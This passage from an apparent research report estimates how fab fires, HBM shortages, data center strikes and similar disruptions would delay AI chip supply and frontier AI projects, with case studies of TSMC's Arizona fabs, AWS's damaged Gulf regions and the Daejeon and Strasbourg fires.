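TSMC could probably beat that schedule for a single fab. In October 2026 it had nearly 20 factories under construction, according to the transcript in 张's *台积电法说会*. It could send tools meant for a new fab to the damaged one, or equip a half-finished building sooner. But TSMC was already counting on those factories to increase its output, so customers would still lose chips later, when output grew more slowly than planned.

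### How long a new fab takes: the case of Arizona

TSMC builds a fab in three main phases, according to Patel and colleagues. Contractors first put up the foundation, steel frame and outer walls. They then install the cleanroom, power, piping and other systems, and finally connect the production tools. Before the tools move in, TSMC checks that the temperature, pressure and humidity are stable, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC brings its most advanced chipmaking node to the US yet*. Many tools take only hours or days to install and tune, but a large fab can have more than a thousand of them.

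After that, engineers have to qualify the production lines and raise output, which can take up to a year, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Accelerates Arizona 2nd Fab* (2025). TSMC's projects in the United States show how these stages add up:

| Project | Construction | First production tools | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona, first fab | Began in 2021 | December 2022 | Late 2024 |
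| Arizona, second fab | Building finished in 2025 | Second half of 2026 | Third quarter of 2027 (target) |
| Arizona, third fab | Under way | September 2027 (planned) | By the end of the decade (target) |
| Arizona, first packaging plant | Began in 2026 | | By 2028 (target) |
| Texas, proposed fab | Not started | Mostly 2030 (planned) | 2031 (planned) |

TSMC decided to build in Arizona in 2020 and broke ground in 2021, according to Borecraft's *TSMC’s Arizona fab is finally profitable after $1.25B in losses* (2026). The first fab therefore took three to four years to go from groundbreaking to volume production, well within Wei's range. About two of those years came after the tools began arriving.

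The second fab should get through that last stage in about a year. Focus Taiwan reported that TSMC had moved the fab's production date up from 2028 to the second half of 2027 because American customers wanted chips sooner, and in October the company narrowed the target to the third quarter. Even so, the fab will start shipping chips in volume well over a year after its building was finished in 2025. GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) points out that a completed building is generally a poor guide to how many chips are ready to ship.

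Later projects have longer or vaguer schedules. Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* that the third fab will receive its tools in September 2027. TSMC broke ground on the fifth fab on December 4, 2026, but gave no production date. It has also proposed a $22.6 billion fab in Texas that would start production in 2031. Downing (2026) reports in *TSMC’s $22.6 billion Texas plan wouldn’t make 2nm-or-better chips until 2031* that tools and equipment make up $14 billion of the cost, most of it budgeted for 2030.

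Location also affects the schedule. Patel and colleagues found that permits take about twice as long in the United States as in Taiwan. In October 2026, TSMC announced another 3-nanometer fab in Taiwan that it expects to reach volume production in the first half of 2028, at most 20 months later. That is less time than Wei allows for construction alone, so TSMC had probably done some of the work before the announcement.

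All of these are peacetime schedules. In an emergency, a government could speed up permits and a chipmaker could pay contractors to work around the clock, but neither would do much to get tools delivered sooner. TSMC acknowledged in October that the supply of equipment was tight, and packaging tools alone take at least seven to nine months to arrive.

Chen writes in *TSMC reportedly set to build 12 Arizona fabs* that packaging plants are easier to build than fabs. TSMC started work on its first American packaging plant in 2026 and aims to have it producing by 2028. A lost packaging plant would therefore probably take about two years to replace, compared with three to five years for a fab.

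### What if Taiwan's foundries were lost?

In a 2021 study, BCG and SIA considered an extreme case in which the world lost all of Taiwan's foundries, the fabs that make chips for other companies. They estimated that a one-year loss would cost electronics makers about $490 billion in revenue. If the loss were permanent, the rest of the world would need at least three years and $350 billion to replace the lost capacity.

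That study covered all kinds of chips and predates the AI boom, so both amounts would be higher today. But $350 billion looks less daunting than it did then. TSMC alone budgeted $60 billion to $64 billion for investment in 2026 and plans to spend $265 billion in Arizona. At its 2026 rate, it would invest $350 billion in less than six years.

Patel and colleagues are far more pessimistic, writing that restoring advanced chipmaking from zero would take decades. They mention this in passing, in an argument about why governments subsidize fabs, and don't show how they reached the estimate.

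Both estimates seem too extreme. Three years is the low end of Wei's range for a single fab, and after the loss of Taiwan, companies would need to build many at once while competing for the same tools and engineers. But TSMC already makes 4-nanometer chips in Arizona, and Samsung and Intel have advanced processes of their own, so companies would have existing technology to build on. Five to ten years is a more plausible guess for rebuilding most of the capacity, and the lower end would require many of TSMC's engineers to keep working outside Taiwan. When Patel and colleagues wrote, 87% of TSMC's employees worked in Taiwan.

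Overseas fabs have made lost production only modestly easier to replace since 2021. Besides the Arizona fabs, TSMC plans to make 3-nanometer chips in Japan from 2028. Over the next several years, however, it will build 13 advanced fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan and only five or six abroad. It also starts each new process in Taiwan, where production teams can work closely with its researchers. Taiwan's share of advanced capacity will therefore probably fall slowly.

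The first Arizona fab is also smaller than the ones that will follow it, and it still depends on Asia. Most of TSMC's raw-material suppliers have yet to open plants in Arizona, according to Patel and colleagues. Until the packaging plant opens, many processors made there will still have to be shipped across the Pacific to be packaged into accelerators. For now, Arizona would be more useful in replacing production from one Taiwanese fab than in replacing all of Taiwan's production.

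### Moving work to other fabs

Running the same process in several fabs limits the loss when one of them stops. But if the others are already running at full capacity, the company has to choose which customers will get fewer chips than they ordered.

TSMC has some practice at shifting capacity. It converts tools from its 5-nanometer process to make 3-nanometer chips and shares work between its 7-, 5- and 3-nanometer lines. In September 2026, it was adjusting its allocation as customers' orders changed, and it gave more 3-nanometer capacity to Annapurna, Amazon's chip design company.

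The most obvious way to replace lost AI chip production is to use capacity that normally makes phone chips. In the third quarter of 2026, phones brought in 21% of TSMC's revenue, while high-performance computing, which includes AI accelerators along with other processors, brought in 68%. If TSMC lost 10% of its output of every product, it could restore high-performance computing to its previous level by giving up a bit more than a third of its remaining phone production. If it lost more than about 24%, even giving up all phone production would not be enough.

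This is only a rough guide, because revenue is a poor measure of wafers and some phone chips use older processes. TSMC might also be unwilling to shift capacity from phone chips to AI chips. Wei told investors in April that the company does not favor some customers over others when capacity is tight. The reserve is also shrinking relative to what it would have to cover, as phones' share of revenue has fallen from 26% in the first quarter.

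Switching also takes time. TSMC can't turn a half-finished phone chip into an AI processor, so it would have to start with blank wafers. The first additional processors would leave the fab about 17 weeks after the decision to switch, and they would still need packaging and HBM.

Chips in stock could help cover those months, but there are probably few of them. TSMC had 82 days of inventory at the end of September 2026, but much of that is unfinished wafers inside the fabs, where the same accident could spoil them. Finished accelerators tend to go straight into use. TSMC checks the progress of its customers' data centers, down to the buildings and racks, to make sure its chips won't sit in inventory.

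### Why customers can't simply switch suppliers

Engineers design a processor for one company's manufacturing process. To move it to another company's, they have to redo much of the design, make test chips and check the results. Wei says it takes about five years to adopt a new process, from learning how it works to producing in volume.

TSMC benefits if customers believe that leaving is difficult, and Wei's five-year figure includes time to prepare new capacity. A customer could probably move an existing product sooner if another fab already had room, but moving a complex accelerator would still take years. Samsung and Intel are the only plausible alternatives.

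Moving to another TSMC fab is much easier, though customers still have to qualify their designs on the new line, which some are doing in advance. According to GeekRadar, AMD says it has validated its fifth-generation server processors in Arizona, so it should be able to increase production there more quickly if another site fails, provided TSMC has spare capacity.

The evidence from Arizona is also less reassuring for accelerators than for smaller chips. In 2024, the head of TSMC Arizona said that its early yield was about four percentage points higher than at comparable fabs in Taiwan. Patel and colleagues note that the process was more than two years old and that the fab was mainly making chips of around 100 square millimeters. Nvidia's largest processors measure almost 800 square millimeters. Larger chips are more likely to contain a defect, so a fab that makes good phone chips may need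 longer to make accelerators equally well.

Customers have more choice in packaging. Some have turned to the American company Amkor, Taiwan's UMC and Intel. Wei said in July that TSMC welcomed Intel's alternative because it would handle some of the demand. But these companies don't all use the same technology as CoWoS, so a customer that switches may have to change and requalify its design.

### How the memory shortage limits substitution

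A delay at SK Hynix in 2026 tested whether one HBM supplier could substitute for another. Signal-timing problems in HBM4, its newest generation, held up customers' approval and pushed volume production back to the third quarter. SK Hynix moved some capacity to ordinary DRAM in the meantime, according to TrendForce, cited by 권. Samsung had been shipping its own HBM4 since February. Its share of HBM revenue rose from 21% to 33% in one quarter, according to Jie's early September report, *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix* (2026).

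The delay was probably not the only reason for Samsung's gain, because Nvidia also changed the production schedule of Rubin, the accelerator that uses HBM4. Even so, the episode suggests that another supplier can step in within months if customers have already approved its product. It also suggests that a memory company can switch production from HBM to ordinary DRAM fairly quickly. Switching from DRAM to HBM would require enough equipment for stacking the chips.

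But ordinary DRAM is scarce too. Worldwide DRAM revenue rose 24.5% in the third quarter of 2026, to more than $192 billion, according to Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026). Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron took 87% of it. TrendForce expected contract prices, including those for HBM, to rise another 15% to 20% in the fourth quarter, as 박 reported in *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장* (2026).

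After an accident, AI companies could probably outbid phone and PC makers for memory, much as chipmakers could outbid other users of helium. TrendForce found that phone and PC makers were struggling to afford further price increases. But AI servers need ordinary DRAM as well as HBM, so moving too much capacity to HBM would leave them short of ordinary DRAM.

Long-term contracts also reduce how much supply memory companies can reassign. About half of all DRAM purchases now fall under agreements that cap the price. SK Hynix has agreements with 14 major customers (Hsiao, 2026, *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted*). After an accident, customers with such contracts have a better claim to the remaining supply, and those who buy at short notice might get nothing.

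### Does having few suppliers make the chain fragile?

The consulting firm Deloitte describes AI chips as the product of a narrow chain of technologies, many with only a few suppliers, and warns that packaging delays could hold up whole products. Its main concern is trade restrictions, which can cut off every factory in a country at once.

For accidents, the number of companies matters less than the number of sites. Fires and power cuts usually hit one site, and large companies have handled them well because they have other fabs, engineers they can send to help, and suppliers eager to keep their business. A small company with a single fab may never recover, just as Asahi Kasei's plant in Nobeoka never did. If many small firms shared the AI chip market, each accident might stop a smaller share of production, but for longer.

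Having several sites protects a company much less when the same problem affects all of them, as contaminated material did at Kioxia's two plants. A company with five equal fabs that loses one for three months loses 5% of its annual output, whereas the loss of Taiwan would remove more than 90% of the world's advanced capacity for years. There is therefore good support for the view that the supply chain is resilient to accidents at a single site, but the case for fragility is much more convincing for a war, a blockade or any other event that stops production across a whole country.

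Memory falls in between. Three companies make HBM, which helped customers in 2026 when one of the three ran late. But two of them are South Korean and earn about four-fifths of HBM revenue, so a disaster affecting all of South Korea would leave the third, Micron, with far more orders than it could fill.

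## How does a month of lost chip output become delay for an AI project?

If factories everywhere stopped making AI chips for a month, the world's computing power would at first be about a month behind schedule. How long it stayed behind would depend on production afterward. A leading AI project would probably lose less than a month, because it could rent chips from other users and choose which of its own work to cut.

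A simple model of installed compute, the total computing power of the AI accelerators already in data centers, gives rough sizes for these delays.

### Turning lost compute into lost time

Suppose installed compute grows exponentially at a rate g, and an event suddenly removes a share f of it. The remaining compute equals what data centers had at some earlier date. The time since that date is the immediate delay:

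delay = (1/g) × ln(1/(1 − f))

The delay is the time a stock growing at rate g takes to get from 1 − f back to 1, so it solves (1 − f) × e^(g × delay) = 1. For example, if compute doubles every 12 months, losing half of it delays the project by one doubling, or 12 months, and losing three-quarters delays it by two doublings, or 24 months.

The first examples below use a 12-month doubling time because it keeps the arithmetic simple. Recent growth has been faster.

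### Three months without new chips

Say that data centers hold 100 units of compute when deliveries of new chips stop completely. Three months later they should have had 119 units, but they still have 100. That is 16% below the planned path, and the formula converts it into a delay of three months. (It has to, because the stock has stood still for three months while the schedule moved on.)

If production then returns to the level it would have reached anyway, data centers never receive the missing 19 units, but the shortfall stops growing. A year after the halt, they have 219 units instead of 238. They would have reached 219 units 1.4 months earlier on the old schedule, so the delay has shrunk to 1.4 months. After another year it is about three weeks, because the missing units make up an ever smaller share of a growing stock.

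The delay does not shrink if the halt also postpones growth in production capacity. Chip output rises each year because companies build new fabs, install more tools and design better chips. If that work also stops for three months, production resumes at its old level and every later increase comes three months late, so compute stays three months behind indefinitely.

A fire at one fab should be closer to the first case, since construction continues elsewhere. Repairing the damaged fab with tools meant for a new one would move it toward the second case. Losing a whole country's fabs would probably be worse than either, because production would not return to its old level after three months.

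### Losing half of installed compute

An event that destroyed half of the world's installed compute would immediately set it back 12 months. If new chips kept arriving on the old schedule, a year later data centers would have 150 units instead of 200, and the delay would shrink to about five months.

They would get back to their original 100 units in seven months. Deliveries grow along with the stock, so replacing the most recent year's worth of chips takes less than a year. This assumes the new chips have working data centers to go into.

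### A serious fire at one important plant

Renesas lost about 50 days of output in its 2021 fire. If the same thing happened at a plant that made a fifth of the world's AI chips, the world would lose ten days of AI chip output, and installed compute would be about ten days behind. A year later the delay would shrink to five days.

For small losses like this one, the delay in days equals the number of days of world output lost. The model is therefore easy to apply to the incidents in earlier sections, as long as the affected plant makes the scarcest part of the accelerator and nobody has spare capacity to make up the loss.

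If the plant were destroyed and world output stayed a fifth below plan while the owner rebuilt, installed compute would be 1.8 months behind after one year and 3.3 months behind after three. However long the shortfall lasted, the delay would never exceed 3.9 months, because installed compute would never be more than a fifth below plan, and a gap of that size equals 3.9 months of planned growth.

### How fast is compute really growing?

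The research group Epoch AI estimates that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. These figures measure new chips rather than the installed stock, but the two grow at the same rate under steady exponential growth. Epoch AI's *AI chips* gives a similar November 2026 estimate, that compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year.

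Other estimates are somewhat higher. The installed stock tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), and Epoch AI had earlier estimated that it was growing 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At those rates, the stock doubles in about 7.5 months and 7 months, respectively. Growth may also be slowing further, although Epoch AI says the evidence is not statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

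With a doubling time of nine months, the main results change as follows:

| Event | 12-month doubling: at first | A year later | 9-month doubling: at first | A year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-month halt, then output returns to its old path | 3 months | 1.4 months | 3 months | 1.1 months |
| Three-month halt that also postpones capacity growth | 3 months | 3 months | 3 months | 3 months |
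| Half of installed compute lost | 12 months | 5 months | 9 months | 2.9 months |
| 50 days of output lost at a plant making a fifth of AI chips | 10 days | 5 days | 10 days | 4 days |

Faster growth in compute doesn't change the immediate delay from a production halt, but it shortens the delay from losing data centers. When compute doubles every nine months, half of all installed compute is less than nine months old, so losing half causes a delay of only nine months. If compute doubled every two years, the same loss would cause a delay of 24 months.

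Even a short delay can involve a lot of hardware. Epoch AI measures compute in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same computing power on paper. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025. If that total has since grown 2.6-fold, the world now produces about 1.3 million H100 equivalents every ten days. That is roughly four times the computing power of Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis that was the world's largest in early 2025.

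The leading projects' computing power has been growing faster than the world's total. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, which means it doubled about every six months. The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. A project that quadruples its compute every year would be set back only six months if it lost half, provided it could resume its old growth rate. That would be much harder if every other project had lost half of its compute too.

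### The months between wafer and server

In the model, lost output reduces available compute immediately. In practice, an advanced wafer spends about 17 weeks in the fab, and its chips then have to be packaged with memory, put into servers and installed. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts the time between Nvidia's sale of a chip and its first use at half a quarter to two quarters, with a median of about one quarter. So a wafer that a fab fails to start in January would have become working compute in August at the earliest.

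The lag between chips leaving a fab and reaching data centers postpones the shortage without making it smaller. If a fab stops but can still use its unfinished wafers when it restarts, data centers continue for months to receive chips that left the fab before the stoppage. AI companies can use that time to look for other supplies.

Operators could also install chips faster. According to Epoch AI, the cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late that year it had cut this to weeks. An operator that cut installation from three months to one would bring its whole schedule forward by two months. It could do so only once, and because chips are already scarce, most operators have probably made the easy improvements.

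### Do old chips matter?

The model also omits the retirement of old chips, as do the totals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. Epoch AI expects retirements to have little effect because chips shipped in the last two years make up most of the world's compute.

If compute grows 2.5 times a year, chips more than four years old make up less than 3% of the total. Epoch AI found that a generation of Nvidia chips tends to fall below half of the company's cumulative computing power about four years after its release. It takes that long because Nvidia keeps selling each generation well after its release.

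Retirement would matter more if production stopped for several years, because failed chips would go unreplaced and installed compute would shrink. Owners would presumably keep old chips running longer, though these use more electricity for the same work. After a short halt, the shortfall would eventually disappear, since the chips missing from 2027 would have worn out or become obsolete in the early 2030s anyway.

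### Can a leading project outbid everyone else?

The biggest omission is that a leading AI project doesn't have to accept an equal share of the shortage. Epoch AI estimates that the five AI developers with the most compute together probably used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI used about 10% to 15%. The rest was used by others, including makers of smaller language models and companies that recommend videos and advertisements.

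Suppose the world's compute had been doubling every 12 months, and a project with 10% of it had planned to grow at the same rate. If chip production stopped for three months and the world's total stopped growing, the project would need 11.9% of that total to stay on schedule. It could get there by taking over about 2% of the world's compute from other users. A project that started with the same share but had planned to quadruple its compute in a year would need about 14%.

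Leading companies have already made deals on this scale. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 (about 300,000 H100 equivalents) and part of its successor from xAI, a competitor. Anthropic will pay up to $15 billion a year, more than it spent on compute in all of 2025. By the third quarter of 2026, its spending had reached nearly $10 billion a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

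An AI project can make up for only some of the lost chips by getting compute from others. By May 2026, the price of an hour of GPU time had already risen about 30% that year without any major accident. OpenAI reportedly rents most of its compute under long contracts, and chips that other companies have reserved in the same way may not be available at a reasonable price. The leading projects would also be bidding against each other. If five companies with half of the world's compute all tried to stay on schedule through a three-month halt, together they would need about 60% of the world's compute.

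This protection will probably weaken over time. In an illustration by Epoch AI, two companies that start with 20% of the world's compute and grow a third faster than the world as a whole hold about 80% within five years. The leaders would then have few other users to outbid, so a chip shortage would affect them almost in full.

### Why a delay in compute is not the same delay in capability

AI models improve through better algorithms as well as more chips. One way to include both is to multiply compute by the efficiency of the algorithms and call the result effective compute. If algorithmic efficiency grows at a rate a that the event does not change, the formula becomes:

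delay = (1/(g + a)) × ln(1/(1 − f))

If algorithmic efficiency and compute each double every 12 months, effective compute doubles every six months. The three-month production halt then delays the project by 1.5 months, and losing half of installed compute delays it by six months instead of 12.

That is probably too optimistic, because researchers need chips to test ideas for better algorithms, usually by training many small models. Parrack (2026) points out in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that AI systems increasingly do the research as well, and a company with more chips can run more of them. A shortage of chips could therefore slow both g and a.

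In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) model how growth in compute affects AI's time horizon. This measure, from the research organization METR, is the length of task an AI can complete, based on how long the task takes a person. In their model, spending on compute also drives algorithmic progress. Because compute and time horizons both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, they derive that growth in time horizons must be proportional to growth in compute.

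If they are right, a three-month pause in the growth of compute would delay AI capabilities by about three months. A lasting slowdown would delay them far more. Under OpenAI's projection of its future compute, the model predicts that AI will reach 80% reliability on one-month tasks seven years later than a simple extrapolation of the trend suggests.

The evidence for this is limited, as Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge. When two quantities both grow steadily for six years, it is hard to tell from the data what would happen to one if the other stopped growing. Their model also assumes that AI can't speed up its own development through better software alone, which has become harder to defend as AI systems have taken on more of the research. Their result is best treated as an upper estimate of how much a temporary loss of compute would slow progress in AI capabilities.

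### Moving chips to the most important work

A company short of chips can protect the work it cares about most. In an illustrative example from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), an AI company uses 64% of its compute for research and development to make its models more capable and 19% to serve customers, while most of the rest goes to safety work or sits idle.

Suppose this company's compute is 16% below plan after a three-month production halt. It could keep its capabilities research at the planned level, but everything else would get only a little over half of its planned compute. If the company lost half of its compute, it could not keep the research at that level even by cutting off every customer. Reassigning chips is therefore a much better remedy for a production halt than for the loss of data centers.

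Taking chips away from serving customers also reduces the revenue that pays for more chips. Some customers could switch to smaller models, which need fewer chips. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* argues that these models are improving fast enough to match today's best ones soon. A company could then free some chips without leaving its customers much worse off than they are now, although they would miss further improvements.

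A single large training run is easier to protect from a chip shortage than research as a whole. Most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to neither training runs nor serving customers, according to *Epoch AI's top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. A company that divides its compute this way could finish its next model on time by postponing experiments, though the model after that might be delayed or weaker.

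### What Anthropic's six-week delay says about a chip shortage

In November 2026, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model until at least January to improve safety and security, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a vast amount of data. In an announcement quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a six-week delay "very substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

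The effect on capabilities may be much smaller. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The group wants a much longer slowdown, so a low estimate supports its argument, but the reasoning behind the estimate is plausible.

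Anthropic kept its chips and postponed one use of them. Its researchers could continue other experiments, and new chips could keep arriving. When pretraining starts, the company should have better methods and more compute than it had in November, so it can make up most of the lost time.

A six-week halt in chip production would instead leave Anthropic with about 10% less compute than planned at the end of the halt, assuming its compute was due to double every nine months and it didn't outbid other users. It could still start pretraining on time, but it would have fewer chips to divide among training, research and customers. The shortfall would continue after production resumed, because the chips not made during the halt would still be missing.

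Two to three days is therefore a poor estimate of the delay a chip shortage would cause. A limit on research compute is a better comparison. Larsen and Dean, also of the AI Futures Project, roughly estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% of each company's compute from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion" by about a year. The term refers to a period of very rapid progress driven by AI doing AI research.

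The cap would cut research compute at their example company by about three-quarters, from 64% to 15% of the total. The installed-compute formula gives a delay of 19 months for a nine-month doubling time, or 25 months for a 12-month one. Their estimate of the delay in capabilities is one year, about half to two-thirds as long. If the same ratio held for a three-month production halt, and research took its full share of the shortage, capabilities would at first arrive roughly one and a half to two months late. The ratio is crude because it combines a made-up example with a rough forecast. A company that outbid its competitors or cut back on serving customers could also lose much less time.

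## How long do damaged data centers take to recover?

Online services can often move out of a damaged data center within days, but repairing the building can take months or longer. After Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centers in the Persian Gulf in March 2026, some customers got their services running again elsewhere overnight. Amazon was still replacing infrastructure more than six months later.

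A data center operator may report a recovery when customers' services are running again, when the building works again, or when new chips have replaced the lost ones. Moving services elsewhere doesn't restore any of the world's lost computing capacity, because they run on chips that were already installed. If the damaged data center's chips survived, repairing the building restores that capacity. Otherwise, the operator also has to compete for scarce new accelerators.

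### The strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centers

Amazon Web Services (AWS), the world's largest cloud provider, groups its data centers into 39 regions. Each region has at least three "availability zones," which are physically separate but within 100 kilometers of each other (Chan 2026, *Iran’s revenge*). If one zone fails, the others are supposed to take over.

The first zone in the United Arab Emirates lost power on the afternoon of March 1, the day after American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader. AWS's main storage service, S3, can withstand the loss of one zone, and it kept working normally. By the next morning a second zone had failed, and S3 began returning errors at a high rate. These details come from AWS's status posts, which IsDown's *Increased Error Rates* (2026) reproduces.

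AWS at first said only that "objects" had struck the site. The Stack reported that the company took nearly 36 hours to confirm that drones had directly hit two of its facilities in the UAE. Another drone landed close enough to a facility in Bahrain to damage it. The strikes damaged buildings and cut power, and fire suppression systems caused water damage. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon’s Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks* reported that cooling equipment also failed.

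On March 23, drone activity disrupted the Bahrain region for a second time. Alkira's *Issues with AWS services in the ME-CENTRAL-1 Region* (2026), a status page from a networking company that uses AWS, reported trouble in one Bahrain zone while another was still out of service from the first attack. In early April, an Iranian strike damaged Amazon's operations in Bahrain again, according to a Financial Times source cited in *Amazon's Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say* (Pattanaik, 2026).

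Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had attacked Amazon because it supported the American military. *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that these are believed to be the first air strikes to deliberately target data centers.

### From "multiple hours" to six months

AWS's estimates of the recovery time grew quickly:

| Date in 2026 | What AWS expected |
|---|---|
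| March 2, morning | Recovery in several hours |
| March 2, afternoon | At least a day |
| March 3 | A "prolonged" recovery |
| Early April (internal memo) | No timeline |
| April 30 | Several months |
| September 15 | Some data lost for good, no date for full service |

The first three estimates came within 18 hours of each other, as staff learned how bad the damage was. Renesas also underestimated its damage at first. The later estimates also cover more damage. The third UAE zone was working normally in early March, but a September statement copied in StatusGator's *Minor Amazon Web Services outage* lists it among the affected zones.

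In early April, Morales's *Iranian missile blitz takes down AWS data centers in Bahrain and Dubai* described a leaked memo in which AWS classed several zones as "hard down," meaning completely unavailable. On April 30, AWS announced that restoring normal operations would take several months. Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* (2026) reported that AWS had stopped billing customers in both regions. Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026) suggested that full recovery could take nearly half a year.

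That proved too optimistic. On September 15, six and a half months after the first strike, AWS said it could not restore data that customers had kept only in Bahrain or only in one of the three UAE zones. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) describes the Bahrain region as effectively offline. The damage there had spread across several zones and exceeded what AWS had designed its services to withstand, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026).

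Arab News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centers* (2026) reported Amazon's September statement that AWS could not restart several sites in Bahrain and one in the UAE. Amazon may not have abandoned the sites, since it also said in the statement that it was replacing the affected infrastructure and would give an update on restoring service "in the coming months."

The war kept interrupting repairs, so the same damage would probably have taken less than six and a half months to fix in peacetime. *Digital Fortresses in the Desert* (2026), by the market research firm IDC, which interviewed cloud providers and their customers, describes how closed airspace delayed both staff and replacement hardware. Tom's Hardware noted that even during the April truce, Amazon risked losing whatever it repaired if the fighting resumed.

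Money was probably not the main obstacle. Amazon committed $220 billion to capital spending in 2026, while IDC puts Amazon's planned investment in the UAE region at $5 billion through 2036.

### How customers moved their work

Customers could move their operations elsewhere before Amazon repaired the buildings. EnterpriseAM reported that AWS was urging them to move to its regions in the United States, Europe or Asia Pacific. Careem, a ride-hailing and delivery company, moved to other AWS regions overnight. According to AWS, most customers had restored their operations in other regions by September, using backups or data they could still reach.

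IDC found that companies already set up to switch between regions recovered quickly, while those that relied on a single region fared worst. Some companies had backups but faced legal obstacles, because data residency rules require certain data to stay in the country. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* discusses these rules and lists three large UAE banks among the companies with significant outages.

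*Impaired Cluster Operations*, a status page from the database company MongoDB, reported after April 30 that customers' workloads in Bahrain could not be migrated, backed up or restored.

AWS also used software to work around the damage. By March 3, it had changed S3 so that customers could save new files and read them back. Retrieving many of the older files still depended on repairing the machines that held them.

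Moving was possible partly because the rest of AWS was much larger than the damaged part. If all 39 regions were the same size, the two in the Gulf would make up about 5% of the total, and the others would have had to take on about 5% more work. The real share is probably smaller, since AWS opened both regions fairly recently and its largest regions are in the United States.

### The Daejeon fire

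In September 2025, a fire damaged the South Korean government's data center in Daejeon. It started in lithium-ion backup batteries that workers were preparing to move, and firefighters needed about 22 hours to put it out. The government initially counted 647 systems out of service and later raised the number to 709. The affected systems included postal banking, mobile identity cards and the main portal for official documents.

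The fire destroyed only 96 of those systems. Staff had shut down the other 551 in the first count to protect them, or because they had lost power or cooling. As at Renesas, most of the equipment that stopped had not burned. But staff had to restore power and clean soot and dust out of the server rooms before they could safely switch machines back on. Some surviving systems also depended on ones that had burned.

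The interior ministry's regular counts showed about a quarter of the systems running after two weeks and just over half after four. By mid-November, seven weeks after the fire, the ministry had restored all but 16. It was rebuilding those at another government data center in Daegu and expected to finish by the end of the year.

The ministry originally planned to rebuild all 96 destroyed systems in Daegu within about four weeks. It had a second building but also needed servers, software and staff who knew how each system worked.

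The worst permanent loss was G-Drive, an online storage service where civil servants kept their work files. It held 858 terabytes and had no backup at another site. A connection running at 100 gigabits a second, which is ordinary for a large data center, could have copied it all in about 19 hours, so the amount of data did not make a backup impossible.

The seven weeks at Daejeon are a better guide to peacetime repairs than the Gulf case, but the building was still standing and most of its servers had survived. The outage was also a national emergency, so the government could give repairs priority over almost everything else.

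### A commercial fire in Strasbourg

In March 2021, a fire at the French cloud company OVHcloud destroyed one of its four data centers in Strasbourg and part of a second. The other two were intact but lost power, and OVHcloud aimed to restart them within about ten days.

OVHcloud never reopened the destroyed building and instead offered customers new servers at its other sites. Its founder, Octave Klaba, said it would add 10,000 within three to four weeks. The company could do this because it builds its own servers and had parts in stock. It also moved surviving machines out of the partly burned data center, which is much easier than moving the tools in a fab.

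An AI company that lost 10,000 accelerators in late 2026 could not count on replacing them that fast. If it had another building with enough power and cooling, it might be able to move any surviving accelerators there.

The fire also showed the risk of storing backups in the same building as the original data. A French court later ordered OVHcloud to compensate a customer whose paid backups had been stored this way.

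### What an AI training run would lose

Training an AI model means adjusting billions or trillions of numbers, called parameters, over weeks or months. The training run regularly saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the parameters and the other values needed to continue from that point. If the run fails, engineers load the latest checkpoint and repeat only the work done since then.

Companies do this because large training runs fail often. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. At the same failure rate per chip, a run on 100,000 GPUs would stop about every half hour.

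Saving too often wastes time, and saving too rarely means repeating more work after each failure. A standard approximation for the best interval is:

best interval ≈ √(2 × time to save a checkpoint × average time between failures)

If saving takes one minute and failures come every three hours, the best interval between saves is about 19 minutes. With a failure every half hour, it is about eight minutes. On average, the time lost to a failure is half an interval plus the time it takes to restart.

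A company can lose an entire data center without losing much of a training run, as long as a recent checkpoint is stored elsewhere. Checkpoints are small enough to copy often. With common training methods, each parameter takes up to about 16 bytes, so a checkpoint for a trillion-parameter model takes up to about 16 terabytes. Sending that much data over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 21 minutes. If the company sends a copy off-site only once a day, it could lose up to a day of training.

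The company would also need copies of its training data, its software and the results of earlier experiments. These can take up far more space than a checkpoint, but they change less often.

### Why a training run is harder to move than a website

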